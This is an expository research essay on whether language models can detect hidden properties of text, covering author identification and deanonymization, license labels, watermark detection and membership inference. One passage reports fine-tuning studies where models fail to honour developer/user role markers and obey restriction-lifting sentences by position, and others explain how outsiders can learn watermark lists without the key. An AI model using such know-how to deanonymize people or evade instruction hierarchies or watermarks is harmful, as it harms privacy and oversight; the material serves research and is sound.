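Models can identify some half-remembered authors if they reason for longer. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. On unfamiliar accounts, its accuracy was 0% at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%. A model that answers an ordinary request quickly may therefore fail to use information it could recall with more reasoning.

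These limits would make an author-based rule uneven. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline to reproduce the work of anyone who has objected. The model may recognize a bestselling novelist from a page, but it will usually miss a first-time author who has also objected. People can also disguise or fake the traces. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of 166 Reddit users it had previously recognized. For 74 of them, it later attributed at least one of the fakes to the real user.

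Search tools can supply some of the information that a model has not memorized. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model with web search summaries of 338 users' activity on the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The model identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. All the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

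A database of known authors can help a model identify a writer more than web search does. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used the older GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author for 1.2% of the articles when the model used web search, and for 78% when it used a database of authors and writing samples that the researchers had prepared. With the database, the model no longer infers the author from the text alone, because someone has already recorded who wrote similar articles.

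### From the author to the license

To respect copyright, a model that identifies the author must still work out which work the text comes from, when that work was published, which country's law applies and what the current license allows.

Fable 5.2 named Joyce Carol Oates, with 93% confidence, as the author of "Lost Child", a short story that appeared in *The New Yorker* in September 2026. A model can infer from this that the story is almost certainly in copyright, since Oates is a living professional writer. But it cannot infer whether the person who pasted in the story is allowed to copy it, because a copy editor at the magazine and the owner of a pirate website could send the same text.

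Inferring a work's terms of release from its author is hard for the same texts that make the evidence on authorship convincing. To rule out memorization, Desai and colleagues used private reviews and texts that appeared after training. A model can recognize the style of such a text because it was trained on the author's other work, but it cannot have memorized the terms on which the text was released. Identifying the author may not reveal those terms, since one author may publish a story in a magazine and an essay on a website that lets anyone reuse it.

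The author may not be the owner. Employers usually own the code that their staff write at work, and many researchers sign their rights over to a journal. The tests counted a paper as identified if the model named any one of its authors. This is a fair measure of recognition, but it may not show who can grant permission.

The books of P. G. Wodehouse show why the date and the country matter. He wrote in a recognizable style for some seventy years. American copyright in works from this period generally lasts 95 years from publication, so *My Man Jeeves* (1919) is free to copy in the United States, while *The Code of the Woosters* (1938) is not. British copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and since Wodehouse died in 1975, both books are protected there until the end of 2045. To determine whether a paragraph is protected, a model that recognizes Wodehouse's style must also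 identify the book and the user's country. It may well be able to identify the book, because Wodehouse is famous, but the paragraph does not reveal the user's country.

Current permission is the hardest to infer. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, so it does not include a license that an owner adopted that August. A novelist may give one reader permission in a private email that never reaches any model. With dual-licensed code such as MySQL's, even complete, current information about the owner's terms does not show which of them apply to a particular user.

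Errors also accumulate across the steps. Suppose a model names the author 55% of the time, as Fable 5.2 did with the ICML reviews, and gets each of the other four steps right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are right. It will get all five right for only about 36% of texts. These numbers are illustrative, and a model can reach the right answer without getting every step right. Most modern professional writing is in copyright, so "protected" is usually a correct guess even if the author is unknown. But a model that relies on this guess will be as likely to refuse the copy editor as the pirate.

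Models can infer status more reliably when it closely follows origin. If a software project has always used one license and its code has a distinctive style, recognizing the project is nearly enough to identify the license, unless someone has released the same code elsewhere on other terms. But identifying the origin is not always enough to infer the status. If the same programmer published the date-conversion function in both packages, a model could be certain who wrote it and still be unable to tell whether the employee copied the MIT version or the GPL one.

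## The view that the property must be supplied from outside

When neither a file's content nor its author reveals its license, someone can still write the license next to it. On this view, a developer should look up the hidden property, add it to the input as a label, and train the model to act on the label. The employee's request would then contain the date-conversion function and a line giving its source, such as "package A, MIT license", so the two requests that used to be identical would differ.

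The formal limit still holds, but the model's input is now a pair (x, s), where s is the label. If every label is correct, no restricted request can look like a permitted one. The total variation distance between the categories is 1, and a model can refuse every restricted request without refusing any permitted ones. Wrong labels reduce the distance. Suppose the code reveals nothing about the license and 10% of the labels in each category are wrong. The distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a model that follows the labels will refuse 180 of 200 restricted requests and 80 of 800 permitted ones.

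Labels can also be changed without retraining the model. If a woman withdraws her consent to edits of her photograph, the app's developer can update her record, and the next request to edit the photograph will carry a different label.

Some tools, such as CopyGuard, look up a work's copyright status for the model. This works for a property that every copy of a work shares, such as whether a novel's American copyright has expired. But a look-up that starts from the content gives the same result for identical copies, even if their licenses differ. A search for the date-conversion function would find both packages and both licenses, but not which package the employee used. To label the employee's copy, the company needs a record of where that copy came from, for example from a code editor that notes which package a programmer copied from.

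A developer can also act on the record without relying on the model to read it. Ordinary software can block a request, or check for a person's verified consent before a model generates their likeness. *Permit* (2026) describes a design between relying on the model and relying on separate software. The developer trains a small add-on module for each permission state, which specifies things like the user's role and the subject area. The module for the current state adjusts the model's behavior as it answers, without changing the model's own weights. The design therefore doesn't depend on the model inferring from a question what the user may see.

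### Training with labels

The best-studied way to train on labels is metadata conditioning, which places information about a document before its text. Ordinary training presents web biographies of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in the same way as web pages that joke about his surname. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each page with the site it came from.

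The method has two stages. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" precedes each document. The model reads this line, but the loss counts only its predictions of the document itself, so training rewards the model for using the address and not for predicting it. For the last 10%, the documents come without addresses so that the model also learns to work on unlabeled text. This second stage is necessary because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when it was used without addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The two-stage model averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training needed 240 billion to reach the same score.

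Web addresses also affected the model's answers after training. It answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came first, but 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Adding an invented address suited to each of the ten tests raised the model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but barely changed the ordinary model's score. A model trained this way will therefore act on a false label as readily as on a true one, so a permission system must control who writes the labels.

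To find out what the model had learned from the addresses, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, which was the same for all documents from that site. The average score stayed at 56.7%. The addresses therefore seem to help mainly by grouping documents that share a source, while their wording hardly matters. This is encouraging for license labels, which need not resemble anything in the code they describe.

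But a label can speed up learning without supplying a hidden fact. In another variant, a language model read each document and wrote a two- or three-word topic label, and training with these labels did about as well (56.6%). A careful reader could get everything in such a label from the document.

In later experiments, how detailed a label was seemed to matter more than whether it recorded the text's source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. A model given full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse quality scores and broad categories of topic and format did not produce this gain. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) made the quality scores at least ten times finer, and training with them also matched 100 billion tokens with 60 billion.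 A classifier had computed these scores from the text, so they did not record its source.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the first of these two studies, addresses helped when the test prompts included five worked examples, but made almost no difference without them. The same researchers also tried the two-stage method and found no improvement over ordinary training, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software.

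### When only the label separates two answers

A better test of the view uses questions whose correct answer depends on the label. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) wrote 1,700 such questions about public life in 17 countries. One asks which department people usually cite for census figures. In Sri Lanka the answer is the Department of Census and Statistics, but in India it is the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner. The question does not name the country, just as the twenty lines of code do not name their license.

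The researchers trained models from scratch on news articles. For one version, they put each article's web address, country and continent before the text. For the other, they used the same articles without this information. They then asked each question twice, once for each of two countries, and counted a switch when the model favored the right country's answer both times.

| Model size | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt only | Country in training and in the prompt |
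|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 21.36% | 24.13% |

The zeros follow from the design. Without a country, the two prompts are identical, so the model must rank the answers the same way both times. Even a model trained with labels throughout scored zero when the prompt lacked one.

Most of the improvement came from putting the country in the prompt. Training with labels added 2.77 percentage points for the larger model. Besides the label, the prompts named the country in an ordinary sentence, which for the larger model was an instruction to answer for Sri Lanka, "not a different country". A model could follow that instruction without training on the labels, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a label alone.

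Even the best model failed to switch answers on about three-quarters of the pairs, although the prompt included the country. These models are very small by current standards and may not have known many of the answers. A label can only help a model select among things it has learned. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of the training data, labels did not make up for it. Similarly, a "GPL" label will not help a model that has not learned what the GPL requires.

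### Labels that models ignore

Chat models already receive one kind of label from outside, special markers that separate the developer's instructions from the user's messages. Developers want the model to prioritize their instructions over the user's. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested whether fine-tuning teaches models to rely on these markers.

They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 2,300 examples. In each, the developer's text set a task, and the user's text could be read as either material for that task or a separate request. For example, the developer might ask the model to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality. The model seemed to learn this well. But when the researchers swapped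 the two texts and left the role markers in place, its output hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain types of task as instructions, whoever set them.

Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this, but the model then relied on a different proxy, treating whatever came first in the prompt as the instructions. In one test, it had always followed the developer's task, but when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the task, it failed to do so more than half the time. Empty filler could produce the same failure, and so could changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, so the model was responding to position rather than to the meaning of the added sentences.

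A model could learn these shortcuts because the markers, the type of task and the position all predicted the same answer in the original examples, so using any of them could lower its loss. License labels could fail in the same way. If most of the GPL examples in a training set are written in C and most of the MIT examples in JavaScript, a model may learn to decline C code rather than GPL code.

The swapped examples suggest that a developer could fix this problem by including the same function twice, once with each license label, and training the model to give opposite responses. Within each pair, only the label predicts the correct response. The developer would also need to vary the label's position and wording, since swapping the texts did not prevent the shortcut based on position.

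Wang and colleagues tried to make the true signal stronger instead. They left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the developer's text and the user's, so that every token's position indicated whose text it came from. With the Llama model, scores rose on three of four sets of tests, in one case from 33% to 62%, but fell from 90% to 85% on the fourth. Training the model to represent the markers more distinctly helped much less.

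Fine-tuning can even make a model less responsive to a label. In a preliminary experiment with the older GPT-3.5, the researchers added a sentence, either to the user's text or to the developer's, that lifted one of the developer's restrictions. The original model refused every time when the sentence was in the user's text and 74% of the time when it was in the developer's. After fine-tuning on examples meant to teach it whose instructions take priority, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. The fine-tuned model would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that included only the user's version, although it had almost stopped distinguishing between the two speakers.

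A model may also read a label correctly but give it too little weight. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, each with a named source. The models tended to favor claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. A fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

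It may be reasonable to weigh the source against other evidence on questions of fact, but a permission label should settle whether a request is allowed, however often a user repeats it. This favors blocking the request with ordinary software when the rule is simple and a mistake would be serious. A model is more useful when the label needs interpreting, for example to decide whether a planned use counts as "non-commercial".

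### Signed credentials and opt-outs

A label is more useful if it is attached to the file and any change to it can be detected. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for this. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed a file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. A valid signature does not prove that the record is true, because the signer may have entered something false.

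Copying often destroys these credentials. They are usually stored in the file's metadata, which many websites remove when a user uploads an image, and a screenshot creates a new file without them. Most files also never had a credential, so a missing one reveals almost nothing. The standard lets publishers link a file to its record through a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content, so that software can find the record after someone strips the metadata. This can recover the history of the original photograph, but not the terms on which a particular person obtained a copy.

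Opt-outs from AI training have a similar weakness. A robots.txt file applies to a location rather than a work, so if someone reposts a newspaper article on another site, the newspaper's file does not cover the copy. Other formats, such as the TDM Reservation Protocol, let a publisher state the opt-out in the web page itself, but anyone who copies only the text will not copy the opt-out.

The signals can also conflict. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found many sites' terms of service disagreed with their robots.txt files. The same line of research found that the number of sites blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, rose sharply in mid-2023. A developer can save these signals when collecting each page and attach them to the text as a label, but may be unable to reconstruct them later if only the text was saved.

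### Missing and wrong licenses

Large audits show that the existing labels are unreliable. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. On each of three sites that list such datasets (GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code), 69% to 72% had no stated license. In 16% to 29% of cases, the sites labeled a dataset with a more permissive license than its creator's own terms. The researchers suggest that contributors often mistook the license on a project's code for a license on its data.

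Records were still poor in 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked datasets labeled with permissive licenses such as MIT, which require anyone who passes on the work to include the license text and the copyright notice. It found that 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full license text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice.

License obligations also disappear as people build on one another's work. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared license. Where every item had one, permissive terms lasted to the end in 95.1% of cases, but each type of license with stronger obligations lasted in under 7%. Share-alike terms, which require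 adaptations to carry the same license, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. In the rest, a model that perfectly obeyed the application's label would miss the original share-alike terms.

Some of these lost terms may never have applied. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, holds that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, so a dataset's license need not bind the model, though it adds that the law has not settled this. The audit of chains also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and their records may be better or worse than those of other models.

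Software can't reliably fill in the missing labels. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* explains that license scanners for code compare names and passages with those of known licenses. This works best when programmers copy the standard wording. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, found no reliable automatic method for identifying licensed text on the web. Many sites show their license only as an image, which a text search misses. Others use phrases like "MIT-ish terms", or declare "All rights reserved" beside a license that permits reuse. A page may also carry a Creative Commons license that covers only one photograph. After an automatic search for Creative Commons licenses, the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only 537.

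### Correcting the records

One objection is that labels only move the problem from the model to the records. A developer who cannot find a file's license cannot label the file accurately, and a model trained on guessed labels will reproduce the guesses. License information for old or widely copied material may be scattered or lost. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes the work of reconciling records from different library catalogs, even for books whose copyright has expired.

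Supporters of this view reply that people can inspect and correct a record much more easily than a rule that a model has inferred. When Mahari and colleagues traced datasets back to their papers and their creators' own pages, the share without a known license fell from about 70% to about 30%. The creators of some of the remaining datasets may never have chosen a license, which is also useful to know.

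Audits can also start with a few popular datasets, since settling their terms would correct a large share of the records that depend on them. In the chains that Jewitt and colleagues followed, 10% of the datasets without a declared license accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on such a dataset had a declared license of its own. Developers can also form good licensing habits. On GitHub, where programmers have long kept license files with their code, 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications had both the license text and a copyright notice.

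*Agaram 2.5B* describes a small correction. The team had a rule that proprietary models such as Claude could write the user's side of training conversations, but not the replies. When they audited their data, they found 37 lines, including some replies, that someone had rewritten in a session with Claude. They report that the released model's data does not include the set of examples containing those lines. They also asked two companies for permission to train on the output of text-recognition tools, and by October 26, 2026, neither had granted it. A developer can record that a permission is still pending and decide what the model should do in the meantime.

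Correcting a record changes how a system handles the next request. If a model has already trained on mislabeled text, the correction identifies that text but does not remove its influence on the weights.

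## Whether models can detect watermarks or recall their own training data

A model can often name a text's author because a person's style shows in everything they write, and ordinary training rewards a model for learning styles. A model might also be able to detect two other hidden properties of a text, which are whether it carries a watermark (a statistical mark that the holder of a secret key can detect) and whether it was in the model's own training data. A model seems more likely to detect these than a text's license, because a watermark influences which words appear in the text, and training data shapes the model's weights.

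### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a watermark that tilts these choices in four steps:

1. Compute a hash of the previous token and use it to start a random number generator.
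2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example half and half.
3. Add a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and pick the next token as usual.

To keep the lists secret, the provider includes a secret key in the first step.

The effect of the bonus depends on how evenly probability is spread across tokens. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If all tokens are equally likely and half are green, the chance of picking a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if a single red token has a probability of 99%, the bonus lowers it only to about 96%, so "Obama" still follows "Barack" almost every time.

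The detector does not need the language model. It recomputes the lists from the text, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, and a green list that covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the formula is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. Text without the watermark would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The z-score is therefore 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a score above 4 as a detection, and text without the watermark exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000.

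In their tests with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, watermarked texts of about 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of next token. These included near copies of human writing that the model had memorized. Code often leaves little choice too, so a model that reproduced the date-conversion function from memory would leave almost no watermark in it.

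A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text itself rather than a fact about who wrote it. The detector's result depends only on the text and the key, so identical texts always get the same result, even if a person typed one of them.

Someone with enough of a model's output can detect the green-list watermark. If each list depends only on the previous token, the same words get a bonus every time they follow "the". An outsider can then work out much of that list without the key by counting which words follow "the" unusually often.

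Working out the lists is harder when each one depends on several previous tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that an outsider with access to the detector would have to submit V^(1+h) tokens to work out every list, where V is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of previous tokens used. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens if h is 1 and 125 trillion if h is 2. But a larger h makes the watermark easier to destroy, since changing one token changes the lists for the next h tokens. The researchers suggest setting h to 2 or 3.

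### A watermark that no efficient model can learn

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that does not leak in this way. The method treats text as a string of bits. For each bit, the model calculates a probability p that it should be 1. Ordinary sampling draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked model applies the same rule but computes u from the secret key and the bit's position, using a pseudorandom function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The chance of a 1 is still p, so the watermark does not favor any word.

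Someone with the key can recompute each u and check it against the text, because 1s tend to occur where u is low and 0s where u is high. The detector scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). The average score per bit is 1 in text unrelated to the key and 1 + H ln 2 in watermarked text, where H is the entropy of the model's choice in bits. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, H is 1 and the average is about 1.69. If the model is certain of the next bit, H is 0 and the average is 1, so that bit doesn't help even the key holder detect the watermark.

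Using the same numbers for every response would reveal the watermark, because the model would always answer a repeated prompt identically. The watermarked model therefore starts each response with ordinary random sampling. Once it has made enough random choices, it combines that opening with the key to compute the numbers for the rest of the response. Responses with different openings get unrelated numbers. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tests every possible endpoint.

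The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, Christ and colleagues prove that their method works for any language model and has three properties:

- **Undetectability:** without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it chooses the prompts and can query the original for comparison.
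- **Soundness:** the detector has a negligible chance of flagging any text written independently of the key.
- **Completeness:** the detector finds the watermark in nearly every response that involved enough random choices. The amount required grows with the length of the key and the square root of the length of the response.

The definition of undetectability considers any algorithm D that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be watermarked. For a key of length λ, it requires that:

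|Pr(D outputs 1 for the original) − Pr(D outputs 1 for the watermarked model)| ≤ negl(λ)

Here negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ.

It follows that a developer without the key cannot train a model to respond to this watermark. Suppose a training method could make a model refuse watermarked text noticeably more often than ordinary text from the same generator. An outsider could then use that method to test whether an unidentified generator is the original or the watermarked version. The outsider would label the unidentified generator's texts "decline" and the original's texts "comply", train a model on both sets, and compare its refusal rates on new texts from each. A clear difference would show that the unidentified generator was watermarked, because otherwise both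 sets would have come from the same source. The theorem rules out any efficient test of this kind. More labeled examples or a larger model would not help as long as the total computation stayed within the theorem's limits.

This obstacle differs from the total variation bound, which concerns inputs that overlap. For any given key, watermarked and ordinary text may hardly overlap, which is why the key holder can separate them. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that undetectability is possible only against efficient algorithms. With unlimited computing power, an outsider could try every key. The input therefore contains the information, but a model without the key cannot feasibly extract it, so training may be unable to separate two categories even when the distance between them is large.

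The theorem concerns the watermark, not the style of AI writing. A model trained to decline watermarked AI essays and accept ordinary human ones might well learn to do so, but it would probably be relying on AI style and would also decline the same generator's essays without the watermark. A fair test must therefore compare the generator's output with and without the watermark. A developer who has the key does not need to train a model to find the watermark, since ordinary software can run the detector and label the text with the result.

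The guarantee also has practical drawbacks. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, point out that this watermark does not withstand edits to the text, and they consider no earlier undetectable scheme practical. Christ and colleagues prove that a user with detailed enough access to a model can remove any undetectable watermark.

### Which watermarks outsiders can learn

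Many watermarks fall between the leaky green list and the undetectable scheme. Wang and Shang distinguish undetectable schemes from those that are only distortion-free. No efficient observer can recognize a distortion-free watermark from a single text, but an observer with many texts may be able to.

In 2024, Kuditipudi and colleagues published a watermarking scheme that an outsider can't detect from a single response but can detect by repeating a prompt. The scheme takes its random numbers from a fixed list that repeats in a cycle, and it starts each response at a random point in the list. If the list has 256 numbers, the model can give at most 256 different responses to any one prompt, so an outsider who keeps repeating the prompt will see the same responses come back.

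Wang and Shang describe this scheme as a simple automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states, and note that algorithms can learn the output of such machines from samples. They also classify the green-list watermark and an early scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as detectable. Aaronson's scheme chooses each token using a random number computed from the few tokens before it, so text that repeats a phrase can reveal the pattern.

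Wang and Shang prove that more complex automata can, under certain conditions, produce undetectable watermarks, assuming that a problem called sparse learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to recover a secret string of bits from many clues. Each clue indicates whether the sum of a few of the bits is odd or even, but some clues are wrong. The proof does not cover the practical scheme they built and tested.

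These results concern what some algorithm could learn. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, actually trained a language model to detect watermarks. Their independent auditor can ask a provider's model for text with the watermark on or off, but does not know the key or how the watermark works. For each watermarking scheme, the auditor takes the openings of 6,000 web texts and has the provider's model continue each one with and without the watermark. The auditor then fine-tunes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to tell the two kinds of continuation apart.

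The auditor judges a new text by giving its first 50 tokens to the provider's model, which continues them 16 times with the watermark and 16 times without. Software then compares the text with both sets of continuations, using the fine-tuned model's activations and a second model's estimates of how predictable the words are.

The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, was at least 0.99 for the basic green-list scheme. It was lower for two schemes designed not to distort the model's word choices: 0.90 to 0.96 for Google's SynthID and 0.83 to 0.92 for Unbiased. These scores are high enough to show that the watermarks are detectable, but too low to justify accusing a writer. On one set of texts, the detector flagged 87.5% of the text watermarked with SynthID, but also 21.5% of the text without a watermark.

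The fine-tuned model could also judge texts without the 16 pairs of reference texts, though less accurately for SynthID and Unbiased. Training can therefore make a model respond to a watermark whose key it lacks, if the scheme leaves detectable traces in the text and someone supplies labeled examples, which ordinary training does not provide. The auditor also has to train a new detector for each combination of watermark and generator, and probably whenever the provider changes the key. None of the seven schemes tested was undetectable in Christ and colleagues' sense. The same method could do no better than guess on a scheme that met their definition.

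### Marks made of unusual characters

Some marks are much easier for a model to notice. They hide a message in existing text by adding invisible characters or replacing letters and spaces with lookalikes. The text looks ordinary to a person, but a language model may receive different tokens.

*Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) used ten methods to hide the words "Secret Message" in a passage of dummy text, then asked six models whether each version contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about all ten versions and about the original passage. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one, and the other three models missed more.

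The models were much worse at reading the message. When Hellmeier told them only the name of the method or of its inventors, none recovered the exact message, although Gemini 2.5 Pro once came close with "this is a secret message". When they were also given the program's source code, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recovered both words from about half of the texts. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered only the word "Secret", and only from two texts. It usually answered with some version of "Hello World".

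The test is small and includes only one unmarked passage, so it gives little evidence of how often these models would wrongly flag ordinary documents. All six models are also old by current standards, and newer ones may decode more of these marks, since the characters are in the input and the decoding rules are public. Encrypting the message before hiding it would stop a model from reading it, but not from noticing the odd characters.

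### Recognizing training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. You can't tell from the text alone, because the same article may be in one model's training data but not another's. But training on a text changes the model's weights, so the model may respond to that text differently afterward.

The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. However, the loss is also low on text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice. Stronger methods correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the tested model resembles.

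This takes so much computation that researchers had tried it only on small models and datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They split a large collection of web text at random, so that the texts in a model's training data differed from the rest only by chance.

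The method worked, but poorly, on models trained for a single pass over an amount of text typical for their size. The highest AUROC was just under 0.70, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.55. The method worked better when a model had trained on the same data repeatedly. The score for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.57 after one pass through its data to 0.80 after ten.

Verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. For many texts in the training data, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and changing the order of the training data could reverse the verdict. The method could still identify some training texts that the model was very unlikely to reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. For the easiest one,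 they estimate that a 90% chance of success would take more than 230,000 attempts.

Each of these attacks compared a model with 128 others, which a model answering a user cannot do. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that need less computation, including some that rely on the model's own answers. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so they could check whether each text was in that data. They matched texts inside and outside the training data on the words used and, where possible, on date and quality. They also excluded outside texts that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data.

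The best of 18 methods, one of the simplest, had an average AUROC of 0.68. It adjusts the model's loss on a text for how much ordinary compression software can shrink that text. Two methods that prompt the model directly averaged 0.49, no better than guessing. In one, the model completes a text from its opening, and in the other, it picks the original from several reworded versions.

Another method, MIA-Tuner, trains the model itself to act as the detector. It scored 0.55 on the kinds of text it had trained on and 0.49 on other kinds. These scores are the most direct evidence on whether a developer could make a model treat its own training data differently. They are discouraging, though a better training method might work better.

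The results depended heavily on the type of text. The table shows the average AUROC of the eight most effective methods for some of the types tested.

| Type of text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 |
| Python code | 0.59 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Java code | 0.64 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 |
| School math problems with worked reasoning | 0.90 |

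For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, the best method reached 0.99 on the school math problems. Repetition does not explain why these problems are so easy to recognize, because the general web pages appeared nine times each in the training data, while the problems with worked reasoning appeared only slightly more than once. The result does not extend to code, where a rule about licenses would depend on recognizing training data.

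A good AUROC can also hide a high rate of false alarms. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) warn in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that this happens when few of the tested texts come from the training data. Similarly, most of an essay detector's flags can be wrong when very few essays are AI-written.

Even perfect membership inference would not reveal whether a text was licensed, because a single training set can contain licensed, public domain and pirated texts. It would help only if the developer had a record of each text's status.

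### How a date can pass for detection

Earlier studies of membership inference reported scores of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of these scores depended on how researchers had chosen the texts. Researchers can easily find texts that a model cannot have seen by taking ones published after its training ended. Four of the eight earlier benchmarks that Shi and colleagues list compare older texts with newer ones in this way. One of them, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia material from before 2017 as the training texts and compares it with texts from after 2023.

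A program could do well on such a test without any access to the model. For example, it could correctly label every passage about the 2024 Olympics "not in the training data" from the date alone. Differences in topic cause the same problem. If most of the training texts are about chemistry and most of the others are about football, a program that only checks for chemical terms will appear to detect training data. A developer who used such examples to train a model to decline its own training data might get one that declines old texts or chemistry instead.

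Shi and colleagues checked their matched texts for this problem with a classifier that used only the words, not the model. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of 0.50 for every type of text. They then made a mismatched version by choosing the training texts at random and leaving the other texts unchanged.

The mismatch changed the methods' scores by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, it raised the plain loss method's score by 0.29 and lowered the score of the method that adjusts for compression by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real ability or make one appear where there is none, and researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

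### A trace of when the model learned something

A model may carry other information about its training that does not depend on the wording of the input. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's activations reveal when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string of letters, so that neither the name nor earlier training would identify the person. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on one group after another.

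They then asked the model about each invented name, using questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does this name mean?" The average activations for the six groups lay in the order of training along a single direction. A probe trained to distinguish names in the first group from names in the last was about 90% accurate on names held out from the probe's training, though the language model had learned those names during fine-tuning. Probes were less accurate at distinguishing groups that the model had learned consecutively.

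The model could also learn to report this information. The researchers fine-tuned a model on two groups of names, one after the other, and then trained it to answer which stage a name came from. It was correct 79.8% of the time on names left out of this last step, so its answers drew on a property that the question did not contain.

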